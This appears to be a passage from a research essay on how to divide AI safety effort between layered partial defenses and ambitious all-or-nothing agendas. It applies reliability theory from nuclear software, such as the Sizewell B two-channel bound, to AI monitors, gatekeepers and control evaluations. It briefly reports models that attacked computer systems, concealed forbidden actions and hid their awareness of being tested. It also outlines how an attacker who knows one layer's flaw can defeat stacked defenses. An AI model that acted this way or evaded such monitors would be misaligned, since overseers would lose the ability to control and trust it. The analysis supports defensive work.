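Splitting effort among three weaker versions of a defense stops helping when about a third of each version's failures are shared by all three. Each version fails about three times as often as a single strong one would, so if a third of those failures are shared, the shared failures alone are as common as all the strong version's failures. For a split into ten, the limit is about a tenth, so dividing effort among many versions requires much more independence than dividing it among two or three.

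Shared failures also limit the gain from splitting effort when splitting is the better choice. Suppose a defense built with all the available effort would fail 1% of the time, and one built with a third of it would fail 3% of the time. Three of the weaker defenses would all fail at once only 0.003% of the time if their failures were independent, but about 0.3% of the time if a tenth of each one's failures were shared by all three. Splitting would then cut the failure rate about threefold instead of almost 400-fold.

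The share was about 47% for Yang's pairs of AI judges, so splitting a budget among three such judges would probably be a mistake, even though the model somewhat underestimates the benefit of a third judge. A budget split between a rule layer and a judge could do better than either alone.

### Applying the result to AI safeguards

Splitting the budget is attractive when each share still buys a fairly good defense and the defenses fail for different reasons. Both conditions may hold when the goal is to stop ordinary criminals from misusing a chatbot. When the goal is to contain a system far more able than its overseers, even the full budget might buy a defense that usually fails, and the system's ability could defeat all the smaller defenses at once.

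The comparison with software has several weak points, and they don't all favor the same strategy.

A layered safeguard often succeeds if any one layer works, so the lower threshold applies. But a system that stops whenever any layer objects also stops for every false alarm. If three layers each wrongly block 2% of harmless actions, independently of one another, together they block almost 6%. A company that can't tolerate this may require two layers to agree before blocking an action, and the much higher threshold for voting then applies.

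Choosing between one strong defense and several weaker ones is a dilemma only if adding a layer takes effort away from the others. Littlewood and colleagues think the case for concentrating effort on one version is weakest when a project combines products that already exist, or when its developers have already done everything useful to improve each version. A company that can add an existing classifier in a week, for example, isn't really choosing between strategies. The case for concentrating is strongest when a manager can freely move effort from one version to another, which is closer to a research funder's position.

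In Sha's formula, enough effort can make any version as reliable as desired. But some safeguards may have a limit that effort can't remove. Those that depend on human ratings, for example, may be limited because people can't reliably rate answers they don't understand. Once a defense reaches its limit, more money spent on it is wasted, and the funder should move to another one, even if it starts out weaker.

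Developing several versions of a program separately costs more than the versions alone, because someone has to coordinate the teams and design the part that combines the versions' outputs. Boeing's objection applies to AI safety research too. Keeping teams apart might make their mistakes less alike, but it would also stop them from warning each other about problems.

The software researchers had a correct reference program and a million random inputs, so they could count every failure, and nobody was choosing inputs to defeat the programs. A safety team has neither advantage when it estimates how well a defense built with a third of its budget would work.

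For catastrophic risks, a funder might also care about the chance of ending up with a very bad defense. Littlewood and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which adding a second version halves the average failure rate but cuts the failure rate a developer can promise with 99% confidence by a factor of ten. That would matter to a regulator who has to approve one particular system. Someone who cares only about the overall chance of catastrophe should still compare averages, which already count the rare disasters. In each of the two missile experiments, one bad program accounted for about half of the average failure rate.

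### A strong defense with a simple backup

Sha proposes dividing effort unequally between two programs. Because the failure rate depends on complexity as well as effort, a simple program can become very reliable with little effort. Sha would therefore use a complex program for normal work and switch to a simple one, which meets only the critical requirements, when the complex one fails. Similarly, power steering makes the wheel easy to turn, but a mechanical link lets the driver keep steering if the power fails.

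The slides also give the example of a programmer, Joe, who has to write a routine that sorts a list. Joe is sure he can write a slow one correctly and has an even chance of getting a faster, more complicated one right. A slow, correct routine earns a B and an incorrect one fails. If Joe runs the fast routine, checks its result and falls back on the slow one if the result is wrong, he has a good chance of an A and little risk of failing.

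Suppose a developer could spend its whole budget on one complex defense that fails 10% of the time. If it instead split the budget equally among three equally complex defenses, any one of which would be enough, all three would fail together 2% of the time, assuming their failures were independent. If it spent four-fifths of the budget on the complex defense and one-fifth on a backup with a tenth of the complexity, Sha's formula gives failure rates of about 12% and 5%. Under the same assumption, both would fail together about 0.6% of the time.

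This depends on noticing the complex program's failure in time to switch, which is easy for a sorted list and much harder for an AI system's plan. It also depends on finding a simple version of the critical requirement. Pike also questions whether even a monitor that works on a very different principle can be expected to fail independently of the program it checks. Independent failure is more plausible here than among three programs that do the same job, but Pike asks for evidence of it.

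## Combining a component that may be perfect with partial defenses

The failure rates of Sha's complex program and its simple backup can be multiplied only if the two fail independently, and Pike was right to ask for evidence that they do. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) avoid that assumption by multiplying the complex part's failure rate by the chance that the simple part contains any dangerous fault, rather than by the simple part's failure rate. A part simple enough for such an estimate is a *possibly perfect component*.

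### Two protection systems at Sizewell B

The idea came from one author's work in the early 1990s on assessing the Sizewell B reactor. The reactor has two protection systems, and either can shut it down. The primary one runs on about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its backup equipment. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults, so the system was required to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands, which are occasions when the reactor needs to shut down.

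The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less, and doesn't depend on software. Because it is simple, its engineers might have been able to claim that its design had no faults. Littlewood and Rushby expected that regulators wouldn't accept this claim as certain, but might accept a high probability that it was true.

A "perfect" component, as the word is used here, never suffers the critical failure, however long it runs. It may still depart from its detailed requirements in harmless ways.

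### The proof

The complex system is A and the simple one is B. The chance that A fails on a randomly chosen demand is pA, and the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand, is pB.

1. Either system can make the reactor safe, so the pair fails only if both fail.
2. If B is perfect, it doesn't fail on any demand. The pair can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
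3. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does. The chance that the pair fails is then at most the chance that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
4. B was either perfect or imperfect before this demand arrived. Learning that B is imperfect tells us nothing about whether today's demand is one that defeats A, so the two chances multiply.

The result is:

P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

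The fourth step doesn't work for two fallible layers, because some demands are hard for both, so one layer's failure is evidence that the demand is a hard one. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference with two urns. One holds every demand that could arrive, with a black ball for each demand that defeats A. The other holds every program that B's developers might have produced, with a black ball for each flawed one. Draws from the two urns are independent. With two fallible layers, a single draw from the urn of demands determines whether each layer fails.

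The theorem's third step pessimistically treats a flawed B as useless, so nobody has to measure how much A and B overlap.

The whole protection system at Sizewell B had to fail less than once in 10 million demands. If the software only just met its own target, the backup could have at most a one-in-10,000 chance of a dangerous design fault under the theorem.

### A verified gatekeeper behind a stack of partial defenses

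*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends guarding AI in a similar way. Engineers need to understand any critical component almost completely, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI. They would therefore surround the AI with simpler systems, some of them conventional software that engineers can check thoroughly. The following example applies the theorem to that idea using invented numbers. The step from reactors to AI safeguards is an extrapolation.

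Take the laboratory whose AI orders DNA from a machine. Suppose its partial defenses (a model trained to refuse, a classifier and a monitor) together miss 5% of dangerous orders. The laboratory adds a small verified gatekeeper that lets the machine make only sequences on an approved list. Assessors think there is a 30% chance that the gatekeeper has a flaw that could let a dangerous order through. The chance that a dangerous order gets past both protections is therefore at most 1.5% (5% × 30%).

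An ordinary fourth layer that missed 30% of dangerous orders would also bring the rate down to 1.5% if its failures were independent of the others. But if it missed everything the first three missed, the rate would stay at 5%. With the gatekeeper, the rate is 1.5% even under the worst possible overlap.

If the laboratory relied on the gatekeeper alone, as much as 30% of the danger could remain, since a flaw might let every dangerous order through. To guarantee a 1.5% failure rate, the assessors would then have to be 98.5% sure that the gatekeeper was perfect. With the other defenses in place, they need to be only 70% sure. This lower requirement helps a conjunctive agenda a lot, because its weakness is that nobody can be very sure that every part is right. Even if researchers end up much less confident in the agenda than they originally aimed to be, it can still cut the remaining risk by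 a large factor.

The gain is small when the component is unlikely to be perfect. Strong automated proving, combined with a 30% chance each of getting the world model and the specification right, gave an 8.6% chance of complete success. Adding a gatekeeper with only that chance of being perfect would lower the stack's failure rate from 5% to about 4.6%.

### Where dependence comes back

The theorem assumes that we know pA and pB. In practice assessors estimate them, and one estimate can affect the other. If A fails in testing, for example, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust B less as well.

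Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the problem well or badly. If they understood it well, the stack misses 1% of dangerous orders and the gatekeeper has a 10% chance of being flawed. If they understood it badly, the figures are 9% and 50%. The averages are still 5% and 30%, but the average of the products is 2.3%, not the 1.5% found by multiplying the averages.

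Littlewood and Rushby argue that faults common to both systems are the only sound reason for linking the estimates. Hard demands are not a reason, in their view. If A does badly on one class of demands, that doesn't make a machine-checked proof about B any less credible, because the proof covers every case equally. They therefore put all the dependence into one number, C, which is the probability of a fault that affects both systems. They assume that if there is such a fault, both systems are certain to fail. The bound becomes:

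P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

PA is the assessor's average estimate of how often A fails, and PB is the estimated chance that B is imperfect, both assuming there is no common fault.

They suggest one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for PA and one in 100 for PB as plausible values for a well-engineered system. The pair then fails at most about twice in 100,000 demands, and half of that comes from C. If engineers improved both systems until PA and PB were one in 10,000, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would stay just above one in 100,000 because C sets a floor on it. With C at that value, the method couldn't support the Sizewell B requirement, however good the two systems were.

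British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors never claim a probability below one in 100,000 for common causes. Littlewood and Rushby think the true figure could plausibly be as low as one in 10 million, but they use one in 100,000 so that C also accounts for any remaining link between the assessor's two estimates. They leave open whether the lesson is to distrust claims of extreme reliability or to look for a less pessimistic method.

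In the laboratory, a common fault might be a shared mistake about which sequences are dangerous. If the biosafety board wrongly thinks a sequence is harmless, it puts the sequence on the approved list, and the people who train the model and the classifier may make the same mistake. Suppose such faults account for one of the stack's five percentage points. The bound is then 1% + 4% × 30%, or 2.2%. The table repeats this calculation for other estimates of the gatekeeper.

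| Chance that the gatekeeper is flawed | Gatekeeper alone, worst case | With the stack, no common faults | With the stack, 1% from common faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.05% | 1.0% |

Reducing the chance of a flaw from 30% to 1% removes almost all the remaining risk in the third column, but only about half in the last. After that, only work on the shared mistake would help.

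Assessors who don't want to choose a value for C can use a rule from *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013), which Littlewood and Rushby sum up as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 90% confident that the stack misses at most 5%, and 90% confident that the gatekeeper's chance of a flaw is at most 30%, they can be at least 80% confident that the pair misses at most 1.5%. This holds however the two beliefs are related. But the average risk could still be higher than 1.5%, because the remaining 20% doubt includes the possibility that the pair might fail every time.

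### Components that are almost perfect

Testing can't easily show that a component is perfect, because a program that fails once in a billion uses would pass the same tests. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, which means having a failure rate below some tiny number ε. They give the example of a reactor that needs protection about twice a year for 50 years. If ε is one in 10,000, the system has a 99% chance of handling all 100 demands. The bound becomes:

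P(both fail) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

Here pB is the chance that B is not quasi-perfect. If ε is zero, this is the original theorem. In the laboratory, an ε of one in 10,000 would add less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the 1.5%.

This small concession makes test results much more useful. Zhao and colleagues worked through an example based loosely on Knight and Leveson's programs. They started with 22% confidence that a program was perfect, the share of those programs that never failed. They then calculated a cautious upper limit on the chance that it wasn't perfect. After 10 million demands without a failure, that limit was still 76%, but the limit on the chance that the program fails more often than once per million demands had dropped to about 0.01%.

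The drop came only once the number of tests was well above 1/ε, so testing is still limited when a program is nearly perfect. After 100,000 tests the second figure was still 74%, but it was 2.5% if the assessors began with 90% confidence. A feasible amount of testing therefore helped much less than good reasons to trust the program from the start, such as simplicity and a proof.

Another of their examples shows the danger of not bounding the worst case. An assessor is 95% confident that A fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and 95% confident that B has less than a 1% chance of falling short of quasi-perfection. The assessor can guarantee only that the pair's average failure rate is no more than about 5%, because both doubts might be justified at once, and both systems might then fail every time. If the assessor is also certain that A fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and that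 B's chance of falling short is no more than 10%, this bound drops to about five in a million.

Zhao and colleagues warn that so many cautious steps in a row may give results too pessimistic to use. One reviewer of their paper doubted that assessors who faced legal consequences would commit to even these few numbers. Zhao and colleagues replied that refusing to guess would then be the safe and honest choice.

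### One dangerous case or a hundred

The laboratory's 1.5% is an average of two cases. The gatekeeper has a 70% chance of being perfect, in which case no dangerous order gets through. If it is flawed, up to 5% of dangerous orders get through.

This matters when danger arises repeatedly. Over 100 dangerous orders, the stack alone would have a 99.4% chance of letting at least one through. With the gatekeeper, the chance is at most about 30%, because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the probability that a component never fails is at least the probability that it is perfect. If the laboratory had instead added an independent layer that missed a random 30% of the stack's failures, the chance would be 78%.

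The proof also applies over a system's whole life, so the chance that the pair ever fails is at most pB times the chance that A ever fails. In this example A is almost certain to fail at least once in 100 orders, so the stack adds almost no protection over that period. If it missed only one order in 10,000, it would have about a 1% chance of failing within the 100 orders, and the pair would have at most a 0.3% chance. Where a single failure would be a catastrophe, a funder should use these lifetime figures. By that measure, the partial defenses have to be very good before they make up for serious doubt about the verified component.

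*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes estimating that doubt from the operating record of earlier, similar systems. This may give better estimates, but AI safety has few such records so far.

### What an AI safety component would have to be

**The component that may be perfect has to be simple.** A language model that judges other models doesn't qualify. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, write that training leaves such models with huge numbers of rare defects. The chance that the judge is imperfect is then practically 100%, so the theorem guarantees no added safety from it. The judge may still be a useful layer, but only testing it together with the other layers can show how useful. Bloomfield and Rushby note that conventional software can check the results of some AI tasks, while other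 guards, such as those that have to interpret images, may need AI themselves.

Even a simple design can differ from the program that runs. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) describes software for controlling AI systems. The software's specification has a machine-checked proof, but the developers didn't prove that the running code matches the specification. Instead, they compared the two on at least 10,000 random inputs for each of seven properties, and the final tests found no disagreements. By the usual statistical rule, this supports a claim that, for each property, fewer than about one in 3,300 such inputs would produce a disagreement, which is far from perfection. Within the first 188 inputs, an earlier run had found a defect at the boundary between two subsystems that the ordinary tests had missed.

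**The component that may be perfect has to be able to make the system safe by itself.** *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, lists two easily overlooked assumptions behind the theorem. The system must have a guaranteed safe state, and there must be a perfect way to tell when A has failed dangerously. A DNA machine that makes nothing is in a safe state. An AI agent that runs a power grid may not have one, because switching it off could cause a blackout and would not stop a stolen copy.

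Getting to a safe state may also depend on people. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines an argument that relies on a company detecting a new type of AI-enabled attack and taking the model offline within seven days. Monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and shutting the model down may all depend on the same budget, staff and research. If these run short, all three get worse, so the shortage belongs in C.

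A component that can shut a system down can also do so unnecessarily, and efforts to prevent this can destroy the protection. In 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines while it still had plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer in charge of the fuel pumps couldn't deliver its commands. A separate device was monitoring the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its output unless both fuel computers had failed, so the backup depended on the state of the system it was supposed to check. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers did this to avoid false alarms.

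**The component has to enforce the right rule.** In 1997 the main instrument displays of an Airbus A300 went blank while its pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor had detected the plane rolling faster than 40 degrees per second. Its designers considered that rate implausible, so the monitor treated the reading as a sign of a faulty data connection. The reading was correct. The monitor had worked exactly as specified, and a proof would have confirmed that it met its specification.

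Littlewood and Rushby conclude from such cases that how well a rule tracks real danger varies from one demand to the next, so it is a matter of reliability and cannot be judged perfect or imperfect once and for all. A component can check exactly whether a sequence is on the list, but it can only estimate whether the sequence is dangerous. A component that makes that estimate is another fallible layer, which may fail on the same cases as the other layers.

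People can also change the rule. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that if existing code fails a proof, a company can fix the code or weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. Under pressure to release a product, weakening the specification can look like engineering judgment. The article recommends that companies review changes to a specification as carefully as changes to code.

### Demands chosen by an attacker

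The fourth step of the proof assumes that demands arrive independently of B's flaws. This holds for reactors but may not hold for AI, because an AI system or human attacker that finds a flaw in the gatekeeper can choose orders that exploit it, and can keep trying until one also gets past the other defenses. In that case, a flaw in B would be evidence about how often A will fail.

The first three steps still hold, so the bound becomes pB times the chance that A fails against someone who knows B's flaw. If that chance is 50% instead of 5%, the laboratory's figure rises from 1.5% to 15%, and if such an attacker always gets past A, it rises to 30%. Developers would need to test their partial defenses against attackers who already know a way through the verified component, because tests on ordinary dangerous requests would make the combination look much safer than it is.

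## Dividing the effort and revising the division

A funder who wants both a verified component and partial defenses around it must pay for both from one budget. The simplest rule is to spend each new sum where it removes the largest share of the remaining risk, then recalculate the shares, because every purchase changes them.

### When the next defense is worth less than the agenda

In the earlier examples, funding the four-part agenda one part at a time meant paying for about 2.2 parts on average, with a 13% chance of removing 95% of the risk. If each part costs as much as one partial defense, the agenda removes on average about 5.7% of the remaining risk per part funded. A partial defense that removes more than that is a better use of the money.

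Each success raises that threshold, because the funder has fewer parts left to pay for and a better chance of finishing.

| Parts already finished | Chance of finishing the rest | Parts left to pay for, on average | Share of remaining risk removed per part paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 2.2 | 5.7% |
| 1 | 22% | 2.0 | 10.5% |
| 2 | 36% | 1.6 | 21% |
| 3 | 60% | 1.0 | 57% |

An independent defense that removes 20% of the remaining risk beats the agenda until researchers have finished two parts. But defenses rarely stay that effective as more are added. When defenses each fail 10% of the time and share a tenth of their failures, the third removes 41% of the remaining risk, the fourth 6%, and the fifth less than 1%. In that case, a funder should start the agenda after the fourth defense, unless a different kind of defense is available.

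The agenda's 95% figure also depends on overlap. If the agenda would mostly stop dangers that the layers already stop, it would remove much less than 95% of the danger that remains.

### People and talent

The number of researchers limits how many agendas a field can attempt. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022, and about 500 do non-technical work such as policy. The 600 technical researchers could properly staff a few all-or-nothing agendas, but only if many of them stopped working on partial defenses. A much larger field could pursue more of these agendas, and it would also reach diminishing returns on the popular defenses sooner.

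Researchers aren't interchangeable, so how much an agenda takes from other work depends on what its staff would otherwise do. A specialist in formal proofs might add little to a team that builds classifiers. Having that person work on verification then takes almost nothing from the partial defenses, even if verification is unlikely to succeed. The loss is greater when people can move easily between the two, as many apparently can. Open Philanthropy (2025), a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, noted in a call for proposals that many researchers had recently switched into safety work and done well.

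### One researcher and the whole field

The best choice for one researcher depends on what others are already doing. Imagine a field of 100 people and two lines of work. Each doubling of a line's staff adds a fixed amount of value, which is four times as large for line A as for line B. The field does best with 80 people on A and 20 on B. If 95 already work on A, a newcomer adds almost five times as much by joining B, although B is the less valuable line overall. Once the split reaches 80 to 20, an average newcomer adds the same amount in either line, so newcomers should choose based on their skills.

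In a conjunctive agenda, by contrast, the first person to join adds almost nothing unless others will staff the remaining parts, while the last missing specialist may add more than anyone else in the field. A researcher considering such an agenda should therefore find out who is working on the other parts.

*A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, by a DeepMind team, recommends that *more* researchers who share the team's goals take a practical approach "on the margin". This advice is about what the next person to join should do, and it is compatible with wanting some people to keep pursuing full understanding.

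### Where the money goes now

Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months on its 2025 call, and more if it received enough good applications. Grants could range from credits for using AI models to the starting budget of a new organization. It listed 21 research areas in five groups. Several are plainly about partial defenses, such as resisting attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, and control evaluations, which test whether safeguards hold against a model trying to get around them.

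The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, made its first grants in February 2026. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the first round supports 60 projects in eight countries. Dividing the fund by the number of projects gives an average of about £450,000. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the funders may consider larger ones, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*.

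The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* divides the work into two challenges: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and designing systems that don't try. Work on the first mostly produces partial defenses. Work on the second could produce either another training method that helps somewhat or a theory that is useful only when complete, and the published totals don't separate these two kinds of work.

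Ambitious programs have also received a lot of money. ARIA's £59 million program is larger than either of these funds, and so is the C$300 million that Canada and Germany have promised LawZero, if LawZero receives all of it. Companies pay for much of the work on partial defenses themselves, and none of these totals include that spending, so public announcements alone could make it look as if conjunctive agendas get most of the money. A funder may also end up spending more or less than a call's budget.

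Counting people avoids some of these problems. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates the full-time staff for each line of research. Its compilers warn that they aren't specialists in most of them and spent only about two hours on each entry, so small differences between the estimates mean little.

The review's entries also don't correspond to the two strategies or to separate bets. Its entry on safeguards combines classifiers, monitors and rapid-response procedures, which may or may not fail together. Its entry on pragmatic interpretability lists Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers among the people involved, so counting names would overstate the number of staff. To learn how effort is divided between the strategies, someone would have to sort projects by how useful each would be if the rest of its agenda failed.

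An earlier edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, did judge the balance. It called defense in depth part of the field's de facto agenda and described the plan as "throw together a dozen things which work in sub-AGIs and hope". It also said the large laboratories were relying heavily on methods for helping people supervise stronger systems, which would work only if capabilities didn't jump suddenly and models didn't generalize in irreversibly bad ways. Dung and Mai's table lists both of these problems as threats to several methods at once.

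### How a shorter horizon changes the answer

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, gave only even odds of the first milestone before 2029.

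The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. Lifland and colleagues interpret this as a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4% under their most aggressive model.

That is a good reason to take the short horizon seriously and not to treat any one date as settled. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for a lesser milestone, fully automated coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

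#### An agenda that needs five years

If dangerous systems have the same chance of arriving in every year that they haven't yet arrived, an agenda that needs t years finishes in time with probability:

q = 2^(−t/m)

Here m is the median arrival time, the number of years until there is an even chance that such systems exist. The table compares the four-part agenda, which needs five years, with a partial defense that needs one year and removes 20% of the risk. The baseline risk is 20%, and neither project is worth anything if it finishes late.

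| Median arrival | Agenda has time to finish | Risk removed by agenda | Defense has time to finish | Risk removed by defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 71% | 1.7 points | 93% | 3.7 points |
| 5 years | 50% | 1.2 points | 87% | 3.5 points |
| 2 years | 18% | 0.4 points | 71% | 2.8 points |
| 1 year | 3% | 0.1 points | 50% | 2.0 points |

The defense removes about twice as much risk as the agenda if the median time to the deadline is 10 years, and 26 times as much if it is one year. If we treat the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts as the deadline, the November forecast corresponds to a median of about nine to 22 months. The agenda then has a 1% to 15% chance of finishing in time.

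Uncertainty about the deadline improves the agenda's chances. A funder who planned only for a two-year median would give a five-year project no chance of finishing in time, but its chance in the table is 18%. The later years matter even more if dangerous systems are likely to arrive either very soon or much later. Suppose two forecasters both put a 60% chance on dangerous systems within two years. One assumes a constant yearly chance of arrival, which gives the agenda a 10% chance of finishing in time. The other thinks that if dangerous systems don't arrive within two years, they will take at least ten, which gives the agenda a 40% chance. A funder should therefore ask forecasters about the later years as well as the median.

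AI may also speed up the agenda. If its researchers got the same 1.7-fold acceleration, five years of work would take just under three, and with a two-year median the chance of finishing in time would double to 36%. A further speedup that shortened t and m by the same factor would leave the chance unchanged, because it depends only on their ratio. AI raises the chance only if it speeds up safety research more than the development of dangerous systems.

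Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. With a two-year median, a one-year pause would raise the agenda's chance of finishing in time from 18% to 25%, and a five-year pause would make it certain. A pause and an ambitious agenda therefore complement each other, because a long agenda needs the time and a pause achieves more if researchers use it to finish one.

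A short horizon doesn't favor every quick method, because a layer built in a year still has to work against the systems that exist at the end of that year. Those systems may be able to defeat several layers at once.

### How the interpretability teams changed their plans

Interpretability researchers have already publicly revised how they divide their effort. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* quotes a 2021 statement of the original aim, in which Anthropic researchers hoped that reverse-engineering existing models might even reveal problems in models not yet built. Amodei later compared the goal to an MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", and argued that the work had to move fast because AI was advancing faster than researchers' understanding of it.

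#### Google DeepMind

This aim required, among other things, breaking a network into meaningful pieces. Individual neurons had seemed unsuitable because some responded to unrelated things. In one image model, for example, the same neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the first network's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

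Nanda (2025) described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how DeepMind's team spent most of 2024 on this technique. For the first half of the year, the researchers improved their scores for how well the features reproduced the network's activity, but Nanda thought they had learned little from this. They then tried the technique on concrete tasks. It was quite good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but much simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

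The team's new plan, published in December 2025, is meant to reveal that kind of disappointment earlier. Researchers choose a task that they can measure on today's models and that resembles something they will eventually need to do, such as getting a model to stop believing it is being tested. They try the simplest methods first. They can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for an objective test of whether they have found anything true and useful, and change direction if they haven't.

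This evidence is stronger against sparse autoencoders than against full understanding in general. But it shows that researchers can work on an agenda for years while measuring progress with scores that have little to do with its goal.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. Lindsey reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, and that safety staff needed interpretability immediately. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking". Reading models' written reasoning was also becoming less reliable. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

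One method from the new direction translates a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another copy to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. The more closely the rebuilt pattern matches the original, the more information the description must contain. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used the method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Other methods confirmed the findings.

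Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on models in use, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defense. By the definitions used here, they are partial defenses. Nanda had made a similar case for incomplete understanding in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He said that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help people muddle through, as long as other techniques filled in the gaps.

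#### The objection that nobody is attempting the hard problem

Critics worry that no one will be left working on systems much more capable than people. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* points out that full understanding might have produced guarantees, such as that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and asks what pragmatic interpretability could do beyond slightly improving existing strategies.

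*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that judging interpretability research by task scores will crowd out understanding. Interpretability methods take more resources to use than methods that rely only on a model's outputs, yet researchers judge both on the same tasks, so only work that scores well survives. The paper argues that translating a model's activity into text fails because nobody can trace which part of the activity produced a given sentence, and because the translator can invent thoughts the model never had.

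The critic who complained of a "marginalist mindset" wanted more scientific work, rather than engineering, because it could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people *know in advance* whether it had succeeded.

A researcher who defended the engineering approach answered that monitoring, control and better oversight could each decide whether a catastrophe happens, though perhaps no one could tell beforehand. The critic put the chance of catastrophe below 50% but doubted that marginal work reliably improves things, because engineering can backfire. The defender found that combination odd. If the outcome is uncertain, many ordinary improvements ought to shift it, for the same reason that Coral's advice was worth much more to a project that started with a 15% chance.

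The defender has the better argument about average effects. Suppose a project would remove 20% of the risk nine times in ten and add 20% the other time. It would remove 16% on average, so a modest chance of harm reduces a project's value but doesn't eliminate it. But the critic is right that knowing in advance whether defenses will work has a value of its own, because developers decide whether to release a system before they find out what it does. Layers that might work give them little help with that decision.

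#### Researchers who still want full understanding

OpenAI researchers kept working on the ambitious aim. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), they trained models to work in simpler, more traceable steps instead of trying to untangle an ordinary network after training. Gao cites this work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* as evidence that the field is still making progress.

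New evidence came in October 2026 from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the old image model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable, and many researchers concluded that networks use the same neurons for unrelated concepts when they have too few. Cammarata blames ordinary flaws in the model's design and weak tools. In a model of the same size, trained on the same data but with improvements that engineers had since adopted for other reasons, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that people can understand most neurons even in very large language models.

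If the hypothesis holds, researchers may have most of one part of the agenda, dividing a network into meaningful pieces. In the first table, one finished part raises the value of further spending from 5.7% to 10.5%. The other parts are still open. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but noted that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs. The post also points out that a main purpose of interpretability was to catch unexpected behavior in unfamiliar situations. An explanation that fits a neuron's usual behavior may not cover its behavior in those situations.

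A skeptic who replied to Gao identified what is probably the weakest part. Answering a question about a model with certainty requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. This is hard in practice because other components sometimes compensate when researchers switch one off.

According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. So the ambitious aim may gain funding at one company just as another company's team turns away from it. This unplanned mixture is reasonable for the field, provided that the teams keep publishing what they learn.

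### What should move the money

These observations should move money toward partial defenses:

- In joint tests, a new method catches many of the dangerous cases that get past the existing stack.
- The agenda's remaining work now takes longer than the time that forecasters expect, and AI isn't speeding it up.
- A simpler method repeatedly beats the agenda's tools on tasks the agenda was supposed to make possible.
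- Developers or governments make clear that they won't use the finished result.

These should move it toward a conjunctive agenda:

- Each new layer catches almost nothing that the others miss, even when it works on a different principle.
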